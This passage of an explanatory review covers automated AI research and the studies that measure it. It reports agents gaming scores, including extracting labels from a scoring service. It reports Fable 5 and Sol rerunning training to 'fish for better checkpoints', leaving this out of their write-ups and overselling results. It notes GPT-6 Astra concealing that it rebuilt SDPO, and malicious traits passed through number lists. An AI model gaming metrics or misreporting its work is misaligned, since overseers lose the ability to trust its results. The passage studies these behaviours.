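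The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On coding questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring service by changing a single answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of this, and agents found new tricks after the researchers blocked the old ones.

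For this reason Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new data. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on coding. So the 97% didn't just come from a trick that worked on one dataset, although the agents could query the test that produced this figure as often as they liked.

A test on a full-size model went worse. The team used Anthropic's production training system to try one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4. This method had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, where the best had recovered 97%. The score rose by half a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they used the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting preferences between answers from the larger model. The best method might do better, but its 97% result comes from small models, and a company that wants to use such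 a method in its next model still has to make it transfer.

### Predicting results before paying for them

The small experiment suited a loop partly because each training run took less than two hours. As experiments get larger, agents can propose many more than the available computing power can run. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's scoring time grows in proportion to the number of language model calls, because every candidate gets a test of the same length. Some companies are buying computing power for this work. In July 2026 Recursive, a start-up that builds automated research systems, announced a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its loops on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon (2026).

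One way to save money is to predict the results of experiments first and run only the most promising ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether language models can make such predictions. They collected records of 2,653 experiments from nine research environments, covering pretraining, post-training and running finished models. The experiments had used 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 65 hours per experiment. Those that trained a coding model with reinforcement learning took about 400 hours each.

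Wang and colleagues gave a language model a description of the setup and a proposed change, and asked how much the change would help. They then compared its ranking of the proposals with the actual ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model averaged 0.51 across five environments without records of earlier experiments, and 0.77 with records from the same environment. In a separate test on five pretraining setups, records from other environments raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

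Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one environment and found that the weakest model with the records did better than the strongest without them. If this holds more widely, a company that has logged thousands of its own experiments, including the failures, has an advantage that a rival can't get just by buying access to a better model.

Better rankings also led to better choices. When the model had to pick three of sixteen experiments, records from the same environment cut the loss from missing the best one by 58%. In a full research loop limited to 24 experiments, the best improvement was 15.8% larger with records from the same environment and 11.6% larger with records from other environments.

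However, past results can mislead. A change to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, had helped in most of the other setups, so a simple statistical method that looks for similar past experiments predicted that it would help in a new one. Instead, the change made the model worse in the new setup, which already used that type of optimizer. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly, even without records, presumably because it could use the description of the setup. Records from elsewhere didn't improve its choices in every environment, though, and most of the pretraining experiments involved models thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

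### Twelve weeks of expensive trials

Long runs on expensive hardware bring problems that don't show up in five-minute experiments. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a loop like Karpathy's for twelve weeks at Amazon, on two systems that help recommend books. Both systems are much simpler than frontier language models, but a trial on one of them took 9 to 19 hours on several chips and cost hundreds of dollars. A trial on the other took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. Over more than 220 experiments, the team ran into five recurring problems.

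| Problem | What happened | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile infrastructure | The scoring program timed out in eleven trials in a row before a person stepped in | For costly trials, a second agent repairs the code before it runs |
| Forgetting | An agent retried a training length that had failed, at least six times, although its instructions ruled it out | A permanent record carries findings from one run to the next, which helps but doesn't cure the problem |
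| Getting stuck | An agent spent five trials in a row on tiny variations of one design | After five trials without real progress, a third agent suggests a new direction |
| Ignoring cost | An agent proposed a model that needed far more memory, without mentioning the expense | The team checks code before costly trials and undoes cheap ones that fail |
| Fixation on the metric | An agent raised its score by sorting books into ever smaller groups, many with only one book | The team added other metrics and checked results between runs, with partial success |

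The loop still produced good results. The metric for the expensive system was how often six recommendations included the customer's next purchase. A hand-tuned version, which took the equivalent of four weeks of one engineer's work, scored 3.79%. The agents' best version averaged 6.18% over eleven test dates and reached 6.90% on its best date.

Adding agents seems to have mattered more than adding trials. A single agent that could rewrite the whole training program stalled at 4.17%. With a second agent repairing its code, it reached 5.48% and stalled again. Progress resumed after a third agent suggested that the problem was the input data rather than the model. Chandran and colleagues didn't run these arrangements side by side, so some of the gain may have come from more time. On the cheaper system, a person made the equivalent suggestion, which led to that system's best result.

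One episode suggests that agents do not always work only to raise their score. During a trial meant for something else, an agent found that about 83% of the books had no purchase history and so never appeared in the recommendations. Without being asked, it added a way to include them using their text descriptions. It could do this only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

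Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loops saved about eight weeks of engineers' time. Their estimate counts failed and repeated trials as work an engineer would otherwise have done, so the real saving is probably smaller. It's also unclear whether customers benefit, because the team had tested the new recommendations only on past purchases.

### Good at optimizing, rarely original

A broader test makes it easier to judge how far these findings apply to agents in general. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models 36 long tasks, such as training a model, speeding up a system or writing fast code for graphics chips. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor starting point and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. A program scored each result from 0 to 1 against an expert's solution. The team concluded in August 2026 that current agents are more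 like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers.

The agents were good at turning ideas into valid programs, with every model scoring at least 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were worse at finding a strong approach early, where the best model scored 0.61. Their results also varied between attempts. Each model attempted every task three times, and the gap between the strongest and weakest models was about twice as large on their average attempts as on their best ones. Running a cheaper model several times and keeping its best result can therefore recover much of the difference. This could be better value, since the cost per attempt ranged from about $4 to $90.

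Notes on earlier findings usually improved an agent's next attempt at the same task, but they could also lead it to accept a wrong conclusion or stay with a poor approach. When agents used experience from other tasks, one model's average score rose by 0.093 and another's fell by 0.017.

Li and colleagues also used language models to judge whether the solutions were original. They took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and only three counted as new approaches. The rest mostly adapted or combined known techniques. The models date from before July 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The tasks also gave no credit for originality, so using a proven technique was a sensible way for an agent to raise its score in a few hours.

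## Choosing problems and judging ideas

In every experiment loop described so far, people picked the problem and the score before the loop started. Picking them takes research judgment, the ability to choose problems, decide which results to trust and know when to abandon an approach. Anthropic thinks people still have the advantage here, and at the company this judgment comes with seniority. A newcomer might be asked to fix a broken export button. With more experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method alone. The most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter.

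Agents have made these decisions more pressing. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so somebody has to turn most of them down.

### Why execution is easier to automate

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with quick, reliable grading. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

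If a team spends six weeks on a new way of generating training text and the model gets no better, the idea may have been bad, the code may have contained a mistake, or the method may only help larger models. The team has one ambiguous result after six weeks, while a loop of five-minute trials running only at night would produce about 4,000 results in the same period. The team also never learns what its second-best idea would have achieved, because nobody tried it.

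There is also no fixed score for choosing a problem. A small gain on the next model's main bottleneck can be worth more than a large gain elsewhere, and that bottleneck changes from month to month. Wang and colleagues found that language models can predict fairly well how much a proposed change will help, but people had already decided what counted as an improvement.

### InnovationEval

In October 2026, Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, a test that leaves much more of the research to the agent (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It measures whether an agent can discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers recently discovered. The human technique used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

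Epoch asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide whether to continue or give up. Because Epoch chose the problem and the metrics, the test covers judgment within a project but not the choice of project.

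Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's brought a small one, worth 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, its gain fell to 15% of SDPO's. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method extra chances of a lucky score. Both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the results, but did it anyway. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, it briefly mentioned the reruns for only some of the metrics, and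 Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

The agents oversold the ideas in their write-ups as well. They explained at length mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged existing work even where their own reasoning showed that the method came from it. A research manager who read only the write-ups might have scaled up two dead ends. The agents made it harder for people to decide which results to trust, which is part of research judgment.

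Some newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. This made them a poor test of invention, but they could still test whether an agent can make a known good idea work. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO when presenting its method, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck too. Fable 5.1's failure seems to be at least partly one of judgment, since it abandoned an approach that people had already made work.

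SDPO is a demanding comparison for the agents because it succeeded and was published, while many human projects fail without anyone hearing about them. A typical team with the same brief and budget might also have fallen short. The test therefore shows that these two models performed well below a published success, but not that they performed below an average researcher. It also covers only one technique, though Owen and Bye plan to repeat it with other papers. They say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

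### Can Claude pick a better next step?

Anthropic has tested judgment on a much smaller scale, one decision at a time. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took the work off course for a while. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

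In 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time. Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Almost any sensible alternative has a fair chance of beating a known mistake. Taking both figures at face value, Claude's suggestions would beat the researchers' overall only if people went wrong in more than about two thirds of cases. In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance which moments those are, so a researcher who always took Claude's advice would avoid some mistakes but give up many good steps.

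The judge's hindsight probably distorts both results. It compared Claude's untried suggestions with steps that had led the work astray in the first set and with steps that had turned out well in the second. That would tend to make the suggestions look better than they were in the first set and worse in the second. Running both steps and seeing which one helped would be a fairer test, but it would take far more resources.

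A Claude judge may also favor Claude's answers. Anthropic ran the second set partly to check for this. A judge with a strong general preference for Claude would have favored it there too, so the 20% makes such a preference unlikely. A mild preference could still account for some of the 64%.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, since every model faced the same moments. The rise is about 17 more moments out of 129, so part of it could be luck. Anthropic calls the result an early signal and argues that everyday research is largely a series of such next steps. This seems right for tracking down a fault. But a researcher can take sensible steps in a project that wasn't worth starting, and the test doesn't measure whether a project is worth starting. One Anthropic employee says the human advantage is "seeing the bigger picture" beyond the immediate task.

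### Longer tasks, but weaker judgment

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is now the most widely used measure of what agents can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, and it usually does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

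In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR updated this work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one human working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when METR's data showed a doubling every seven months.

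The models did worse on tasks that lacked clear and fast feedback. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which is real research work for METR. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results.

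A model with a week-long time horizon can still have weak research judgment. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* points out that human working time captures only part of what makes a task difficult. For example, two tasks might each take a person 40 hours, but one has an hourly test that shows whether the work is on track, while the other gives no useful feedback until the end. They count as equally long, but the second demands far more judgment. The post recommends tracking several attributes of each task, including the combined cost of the people and AI needed to finish it.

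The trend in horizons is more certain than their exact length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

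Agents' time horizons are much shorter in data from work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' scores on a general capability index. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than benchmarks. The sources also count success differently, and OpenAI's unaided success rates leave out tasks that an agent finished after a small correction, so the real gap may be smaller. Even a gap a third as large would make the benchmark a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone in a research group.

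### Epoch AI's own work

Another way to test judgment is to give models work that an organization needs done and hold them to the standard it sets for its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six recent models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against the employee standard and Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

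In Epoch's research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble telling which findings mattered most. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason for caution about Anthropic's next-step test, in which one Claude model judged another. Epoch's tasks come from a single organization that studies AI rather than building it, but they require choosing a line of inquiry and saying what matters in the results, which researchers everywhere have to do.

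Some of these faults go back to earlier models. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) tested agents built on models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 on long AI research tasks, and found impatience, poor management of resources and too much reliance on stock patterns of reasoning. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones can work for much longer. Yet the tendency to settle for a first attempt has evidently persisted through several generations of models that improved quickly at coding.

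### Are new ideas the bottleneck?

If AI progress depends mainly on the judgment that agents lack, agents will speed it up only modestly until they acquire that judgment. AI has depended on a few large changes in method, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, point out that people found each of these only after a great deal of effort, with many smaller results and dead ends. They think more such changes are still needed. Anthropic also accepts that more computing power and data might never produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. If so, getting past that limit could take a new idea on the scale of the transformer, presumably from people.

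Anthropic nevertheless thinks this outcome is unlikely. It argues that such breakthroughs come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are already good at much of this. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could set the direction and leave the rest to agents, so each person would steer much more work. Models might also eventually learn taste, as they learned to explain jokes.

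If choosing problems and judging ideas take up a tenth of a researcher's time, and agents take over everything else, the researcher can run ten projects instead of one. Progress would rise, but probably by much less than ten times. A researcher with time for only one project presumably picked the most promising, so the other nine will be worse on average, and all ten compete for the same chips.

InnovationEval is a problem for the incremental view because SDPO was a fairly ordinary advance, a better training technique rather than something on the scale of the transformer. If agents can already do most incremental research, they should be able to find improvements like this one. The two models that had never seen the SDPO paper came nowhere near it, and the models that knew the idea couldn't fully reproduce its gain. At least for that kind of work, the models were limited by execution and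 judgment within the project as well as by the lack of a brilliant idea.

The strongest evidence for the incremental view is the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI, and observed no bottleneck. People at the company still set the directions, so relying on human judgment has evidently not prevented a substantial acceleration, though it may still limit a larger one. OpenAI's researchers have also credited Codex with helping to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that agents now contribute at least a little to ideas.

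Evidence from public discoveries is more mixed. A METR note from August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), finds that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but not dramatically for optimizations such as faster algorithms. The last finding is surprising because optimization has the clear scores that suit agents. However, the note covers only public discoveries, and companies may be keeping their best optimizations to themselves.

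On balance, the evidence suggests that agents can speed up AI research considerably while people choose the directions, but agents have not yet shown that they can run a research program well alone. InnovationEval also suggests that much of the judgment in research comes in the middle of the work, when an experiment fails and someone has to interpret the failure, so research does not divide cleanly into human ideas and automated execution.

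### Research by people and AI together

Weston and Foerster, both at Meta, conclude from this that companies should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people and instead build AI specifically to do research with people, an approach they call co-improvement. People and AI would work together to choose problems, design and run experiments, and work out what went wrong. Developers would create benchmarks for research collaboration and train models to do better on them, much as they have done with coding.

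Proponents of collaboration between people and AI on research argue that it would be faster than using a fully autonomous system, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They argue that it would also be safer, because people could steer at each step and notice when the system was pursuing the wrong goal. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might do so in a way that ignores what people need.

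Weston and Foerster argue for this but don't test it. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some indication of how much a better AI partner helps. Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But a script's running time is a clear metric, so the pilot provides little evidence about collaboration on choosing problems. Wen and colleagues' more relevant finding is that their nine agents did better when people gave each of them a different, loosely worded direction, which suggests that a little human steering can help a lot.

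The argument about speed depends on people continuing to add something. If agents come to judge research directions better than people do, waiting for human input will slow the work down, and a company in a race will be tempted to skip it. The safety argument would still hold, but following it would mean accepting slower research. Weston and Foerster also expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a system that can improve itself. Their proposal would keep people involved until then, but leaves open how much say people would have afterwards.

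### Evidence that would settle it

The experts at CSET's workshop doubted that new data would resolve their wider disagreement about the pace of AI progress. The narrower dispute over judgment should be easier to test. If new models repeatedly matched the gains in papers published after their training data ended, without inflating their scores, it would become hard to argue that useful new techniques need human ideas. If they kept failing to match those gains while their time horizons grew from weeks to months, the case that judgment is a separate bottleneck would be much stronger.

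Anthropic could improve its next-step test by choosing moments at random, running both suggestions, and having people grade the results without knowing where each suggestion came from. To test co-improvement, researchers could give the same open problem and computing budget to people working with agents and to agents alone. The problem should have no score to optimize, and the graders should wait long enough to see which results hold up.

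OpenRSI, an early-stage project with academic and industry partners, plans a benchmark in which agents try to improve on human recipes for building models. One of its sample tasks allows more than 20,000 GPU-hours per run, about seven times the budget in InnovationEval. It will test whether agents can use a large budget well, when each bad decision wastes more compute. But the project uses fixed programs to check the results, so people will again decide what counts as progress before the agents start.

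## Models that supply training data and grades for the next model

Post-training needs millions of judgments about whether a particular answer is worth learning from. People couldn't make them all by hand, so companies use existing models to make many of the judgments and to write many of the answers. These models' habits and mistakes can therefore reach the next model through its training data, even if the training code is correct.

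### From a written rule to a trained model

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version of this process in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted a chatbot that refused harmful requests, without paying people to label harmful answers, so they wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had a model apply it.

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. The model writes an answer, which may explain how to do it. It then receives one of the principles, uses it to criticize the answer, and writes a better one. Many such rewritten answers become training examples.

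Grading comes next. The newly trained model writes two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices as well as possible, typically with this formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher about 95%. The reward model then grades the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning.

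People wrote the constitution's principles and judged which answers were helpful, but no person labeled answers as harmful. Anyone can read the principles in a few minutes, but they would have to read many thousands of the model's choices to learn how it applied them.

When a program can check the answers, a company doesn't need a model to grade them, but it does need many tasks, which agents can also build. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made practice tasks for teaching agents to do post-training. Their system searched recent research papers and a public collection of tests for usable datasets, and found 547 candidates. Agents then located the data, installed the software and checked that the scoring ran, which left 315 tasks. The last filters removed tasks with unstable scoring and tasks that didn't separate a small model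 from a stronger one, leaving 281.

Gao and colleagues had frontier models attempt these tasks and used some of the recordings as training examples. One filter removed attempts with bad working habits, such as repeatedly changing the recipe without looking at what had gone wrong, and another removed attempts that brought no improvement. On a short test where 0 means no gain and 100 means matching the version the model's maker released, an agent trained on recordings that passed both filters scored 53. Applying only the habits filter gave a score of 31, and applying only the results filter gave 26.

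### Agents that run post-training

OpenAI has released a model that an agent post-trained. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a brief, loosely specified prompt to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the training and check that it was running properly. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the setup already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol's job was to adapt it to a smaller model and run it. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

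*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can also devise the training recipe. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on, one high-end chip and ten hours. It can search the web but gets no starter code or training data. Pairing four pretrained models with seven benchmarks gives 28 tasks, covering mathematics, science, coding, tool use, health advice and creative writing. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit somebody else's model. A language model checks for cheating, and an agent that is caught gets the score of the model it started with.

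The models average 7.5% before post-training. The versions that their makers post-trained and released average 51.1%, which is the human baseline. Rank and colleagues weight the seven benchmarks so that an agent's position between these two scores equals the average share of the gap it closed. This measure is similar to the one for Anthropic's nine agents.

In March 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, or 36% of the gap. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best score of 27.9%.

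The baseline models' makers had the advantage of thousands of chip-hours, but the agents had an easier goal. They trained each model for one test, while the makers were building general-purpose chatbots. One agent got a Gemma model to 89% on tool use, where Google's own version scores 67%, presumably because the agent could ignore everything else a chatbot has to do. Some of the early gains were also shallow, since Rank and colleagues raised the untrained models' average to 18.1% just by showing them a few worked examples.

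*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) tried giving agents the working habits of experienced engineers, as tools and written procedures. Before training, the agent has to check that its data matches the format of the test. Afterwards, it has to look at fifteen random answers and work out whether the failures come from the data, the training or the way the model is run. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9%. On one of the four models, Yu and colleagues also removed the tools one group at a time. That model scored 32.6% with the full set, 26.7% with no tools from the set, and 20.2% with all but the training tools, so using part of a good procedure can be worse than using none of it.

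*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) addresses two habits of AI agents. They stay with their first strategy, which Epoch AI also saw, and they change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. TrainExplorer gives a planning agent a library of more than 300 papers and allows one change per experiment. Using GLM-5.2, it scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for an ordinary coding agent with the same model. Gao and colleagues instead trained a fairly small open model on their filtered recordings, which raised its score from 13.1% to 30.0%.

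| Who did the post-training | Source | Score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Rank and colleagues | 23.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess | Yu and colleagues | 26.9% | 45% |
| Small open model trained on RSI-Dojo | Gao and colleagues | 30.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *TrainExplorer* | 36.2% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with AutoTrainess | Gao and colleagues | 36.4% | 66% |
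| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | *TrainExplorer* | 39.0% | 72% |
| The models' makers | Rank and colleagues | 51.1% | 100% |

The share closed has doubled in eight months, but the order of the top few agents is much less certain. GPT-5.4 without special tools scored from 19.0% to 23.2% across three reports, a wider spread than TrainExplorer's lead over Sol. Gao and colleagues also downloaded useful datasets for their agents in advance. The average hides large weaknesses too. TrainExplorer beats the makers on tool use, but it scores 11% on competition mathematics, where they score 29%, and gets about half their score on creative writing.

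OpenAI uses a shorter version of the test on its own models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores of 50.3% for Sol and 38.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The cheaper Terra scored 51.5%, so a stronger general model isn't always a better trainer.

### A grader that gets worse with use

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in October to train a model to propose better ways of building other language models. Reinforcement learning would have required grades for about 25,600 proposals. Testing all of them with real training runs would have taken over a million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million.

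So Lin and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, used a second language model as the grader and had it predict the proposals' results from records of real experiments. They then ran the proposed experiments on tasks kept out of the training. For conventional language models, proposals from their 27-billion-weight model cut prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.007 for those from GPT-6 Sol. About 39% of the 27-billion-weight model's proposals still made the target model worse.

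Reinforcement learning exploits the grader's mistakes. If the grader overrates some kind of proposal, the model learns to make more proposals of that kind, and the grader's old records become less relevant to what it is grading. With a fixed set of records, the grader eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. Lin and colleagues largely preserved its accuracy by regularly running some of the proposals it rated highest and adding the actual results to its records.

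That remedy requires a measurable result. A training run has one, but there is no comparable measure of whether an answer was tactful or honest.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows what can happen to a small grading error in production. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which didn't seem alarming. By GPT-5.4 the word was much more common, and OpenAI noticed that its use was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

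The cause was a reward meant to encourage playful, nerdy answers. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't. Nobody had intended this. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins also became more common without that personality, by nearly the same proportion.

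The habit could then spread to later models, because OpenAI reuses some of the answers that models write during reinforcement learning as examples for further training. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI had found the cause, removed the reward and filtered the data, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex telling the model to leave the creatures out.

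Mentions of goblins are harmless and unusually easy to find, because a program can count the word. A grader with a slight bias toward confident or flattering answers could pass it on in the same way, but there would be no odd word to search for. Anthropic calls the exploitation of biases in reward models a known issue in frontier models and says it contributes to their tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

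Using a different model as the grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested this by combining several reward models. Combinations of separately pretrained models did better than combinations that differed only in their final training, and both did better than a single grader. But all the reward models shared some errors, and the chatbot learned to exploit those. The models are now old, but the reasoning still applies to any group of graders that learned from similar data. A company also can't simply pick the grader with the best test score. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, reports that better testing of these models hasn't brought matching gains when people train with them.

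### Narrowing over generations

Data can also deteriorate without any grader. In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare things disappear first, because a model that writes a limited amount of text will leave some of them out by chance, and the next model can't learn what isn't there. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

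Keeping a tenth of the original human text in each round reduced the damage to a minor loss. Gerstgrasser and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They pointed out that developers don't normally throw away their old data, and compared replacing it with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, where E is the first generation's error, the error after n generations is:

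- replacing the data: E × n
- adding to the data: at most E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the error grows to ten times its original size after ten generations. If that output is added to the earlier data instead, the error is at most 1.55 times its original size after ten generations and never exceeds about 1.64 times, however many generations follow. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

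This largely answered the fear that collapse was inevitable, but it didn't settle how much synthetic data is safe. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) showed that in a simplified setting, if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, a larger dataset can fail to improve the model.

These experiments mostly used whatever the models wrote, while companies select which outputs to use. Selection removes a lot of bad data, but it can also narrow the data. Gao and colleagues' practice tasks included many hard mathematics problems. The frontier models rarely improved anything on them, so the filter for results removed most of those attempts. The agent trained on the rest was weak at competition mathematics, even though each filter worked as intended. If the next agent were trained on this agent's recordings, it would probably have even less hard mathematics to learn from.

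### Traits in lists of numbers

A model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training.

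Harmful traits also passed from model to student through numbers. Cloud and colleagues took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of normal models.

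The trait generally didn't transfer when teacher and student came from different pretrained models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same weights, a small step toward imitating any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student toward the teacher in general. The pattern is in how the numbers relate to that particular model's weights, so reading them more carefully wouldn't reveal the trait.

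This limits the risk from one generation to the next. A successor pretrained from scratch has different starting weights, so it shouldn't pick up its predecessor's traits in the same way. But a company may post-train several versions of one pretrained model and use one version's answers to train another, which is much closer to the experiment. As a precaution, the company can take the data from an unrelated model, but that doesn't prevent the spread of visible habits like the goblins, which any model can learn by reading them.

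### Reading a few examples out of millions

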